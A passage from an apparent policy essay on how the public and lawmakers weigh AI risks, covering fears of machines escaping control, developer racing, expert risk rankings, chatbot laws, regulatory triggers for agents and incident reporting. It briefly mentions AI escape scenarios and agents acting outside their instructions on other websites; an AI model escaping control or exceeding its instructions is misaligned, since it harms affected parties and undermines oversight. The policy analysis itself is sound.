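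This objection defeats the simple claim that the public underrates the dangers of AI, but people may still not divide their worry among those dangers in proportion to their severity. Many films feature a machine that escapes control and has a will of its own, and is in that sense human-like. When a company shortens its safety tests because a rival is about to launch, it is making a familiar kind of business decision, and there is no human-like machine in the story. People could strongly fear an escape while giving little thought to the rushed testing that makes it more likely. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how unnatural an escaped AI seems compared with a rushed one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that there is little research on how people with different levels of familiarity judge such risks.

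**Diffuse risks get neglected for other reasons.** Racing between AI developers has no identifiable victims, and voters have nobody in particular to blame. It is also a collective action problem, because a developer that slows down to test its model bears the full loss of sales, while everyone, including its competitors, gets the safety benefit. A country that regulates alone faces the same problem.

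In a study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. The groups held responsible are therefore not the most exposed, which weakens their incentive to act. Developers under competitive pressure also have reasons to ask governments for weaker rules. These incentives would lead people to neglect racing between developers and concentrated power even if nobody cared about naturalness, and they explain that neglect better than the naturalness hypothesis does.

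An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could describe the same failure, with the same victims and losses, to two groups, telling one that an assistant with a face and a voice caused it and the other that a program running in the background did. If the first group wanted stricter rules than the second, neither victims nor incentives could explain the difference.

**The rules on intimate uses may be justified.** The teenagers' deaths are enough to justify concern, even though the chatbots' part in them is disputed. Children cannot judge these products well, and a duty to point suicidal users to a helpline is a small burden. Even on the experts' scale, a risk that kills between 1 and 99 people is "substantial", the middle level.

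This is a strong reason not to weaken the chatbot laws. It is also unclear that they reduce attention to other risks. California passed its chatbot law and its law on the most capable models in the same year. Too much attention to companion chatbots would be a problem mainly if legislators concluded that they had dealt with AI's risks as a whole.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Lawmakers could decide which AI systems to regulate by what the systems can do and how widely people use them, regardless of how natural or strange they seem. Laws on the most capable models already use computing-power thresholds, which are a crude approximation of capability. Anthropic sells Haiku as its smaller, cheaper line of models, so a rule covering only the most capable systems might well have missed the false tip, which required access to the live web but little capability.

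A trigger for agents could therefore depend on access, meaning whether the system can spend money, submit forms or change records without a person's approval. The number of tasks could then decide how much the law demands. For the imaginary agent described earlier:

expected serious mistakes = number of tasks × chance of a mistake = 1 billion × 1/10,000 = 100,000

An AI agent that makes one mistake per million tasks would make 100,000 mistakes if people gave it 100 billion tasks, so a good safety record alone should not exempt a very widely used system from regulation. The regulator would also have to estimate the harm done by each mistake.

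Each of these triggers has drawbacks. Nearly every useful agent can submit forms, so a trigger based on access alone would cover far too many systems. Companies could also avoid it by having an employee approve each action, but employees who approve hundreds of actions a day will soon stop reading them. A trigger based on scale has the problem Collingridge described, because it applies only after people have come to depend on the system. Nobody can easily count how often people use a model they download and run on their own computers, either.

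A government could repeat the Delphi survey of experts every year or two and publish the rankings beside a list of its own laws and spending, much like the EPA's 1987 comparison. Saeri and colleagues propose repeating the survey to see how judgments change as AI improves. The experts finished the first ranking in November 2025, so it is already becoming outdated.

A ranking might be most useful for risks like racing. The experts thought pragmatic efforts would cut its chance of catastrophe by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but would cut that of concentration of power by only about two-fifths, from 18% to 11%. If they are right, racing is both neglected and comparatively easy to reduce. But the researchers deliberately kept their description of "pragmatic" efforts brief, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. The researchers also did not ask which measures would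 work or what they would cost.

Rankings can also reflect the experts' own biases. Only 26.8% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top concerns, so a different group of participants could easily change the order. A government could reduce these problems by adding forecasters with good records, drawing participants at random from a wider pool, and asking about psychological harm and the cost of remedies, though it could still ignore the answers.

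Companies could be required to report when an agent acts outside its instructions on someone else's website, even if no harm results. Regulators would then learn about these failures without waiting for a company to publish them. However, companies can only report incidents they notice. Published reports may also be vague. For example, Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Officials could also get used to a long list of harmless incidents and stop paying attention to it.
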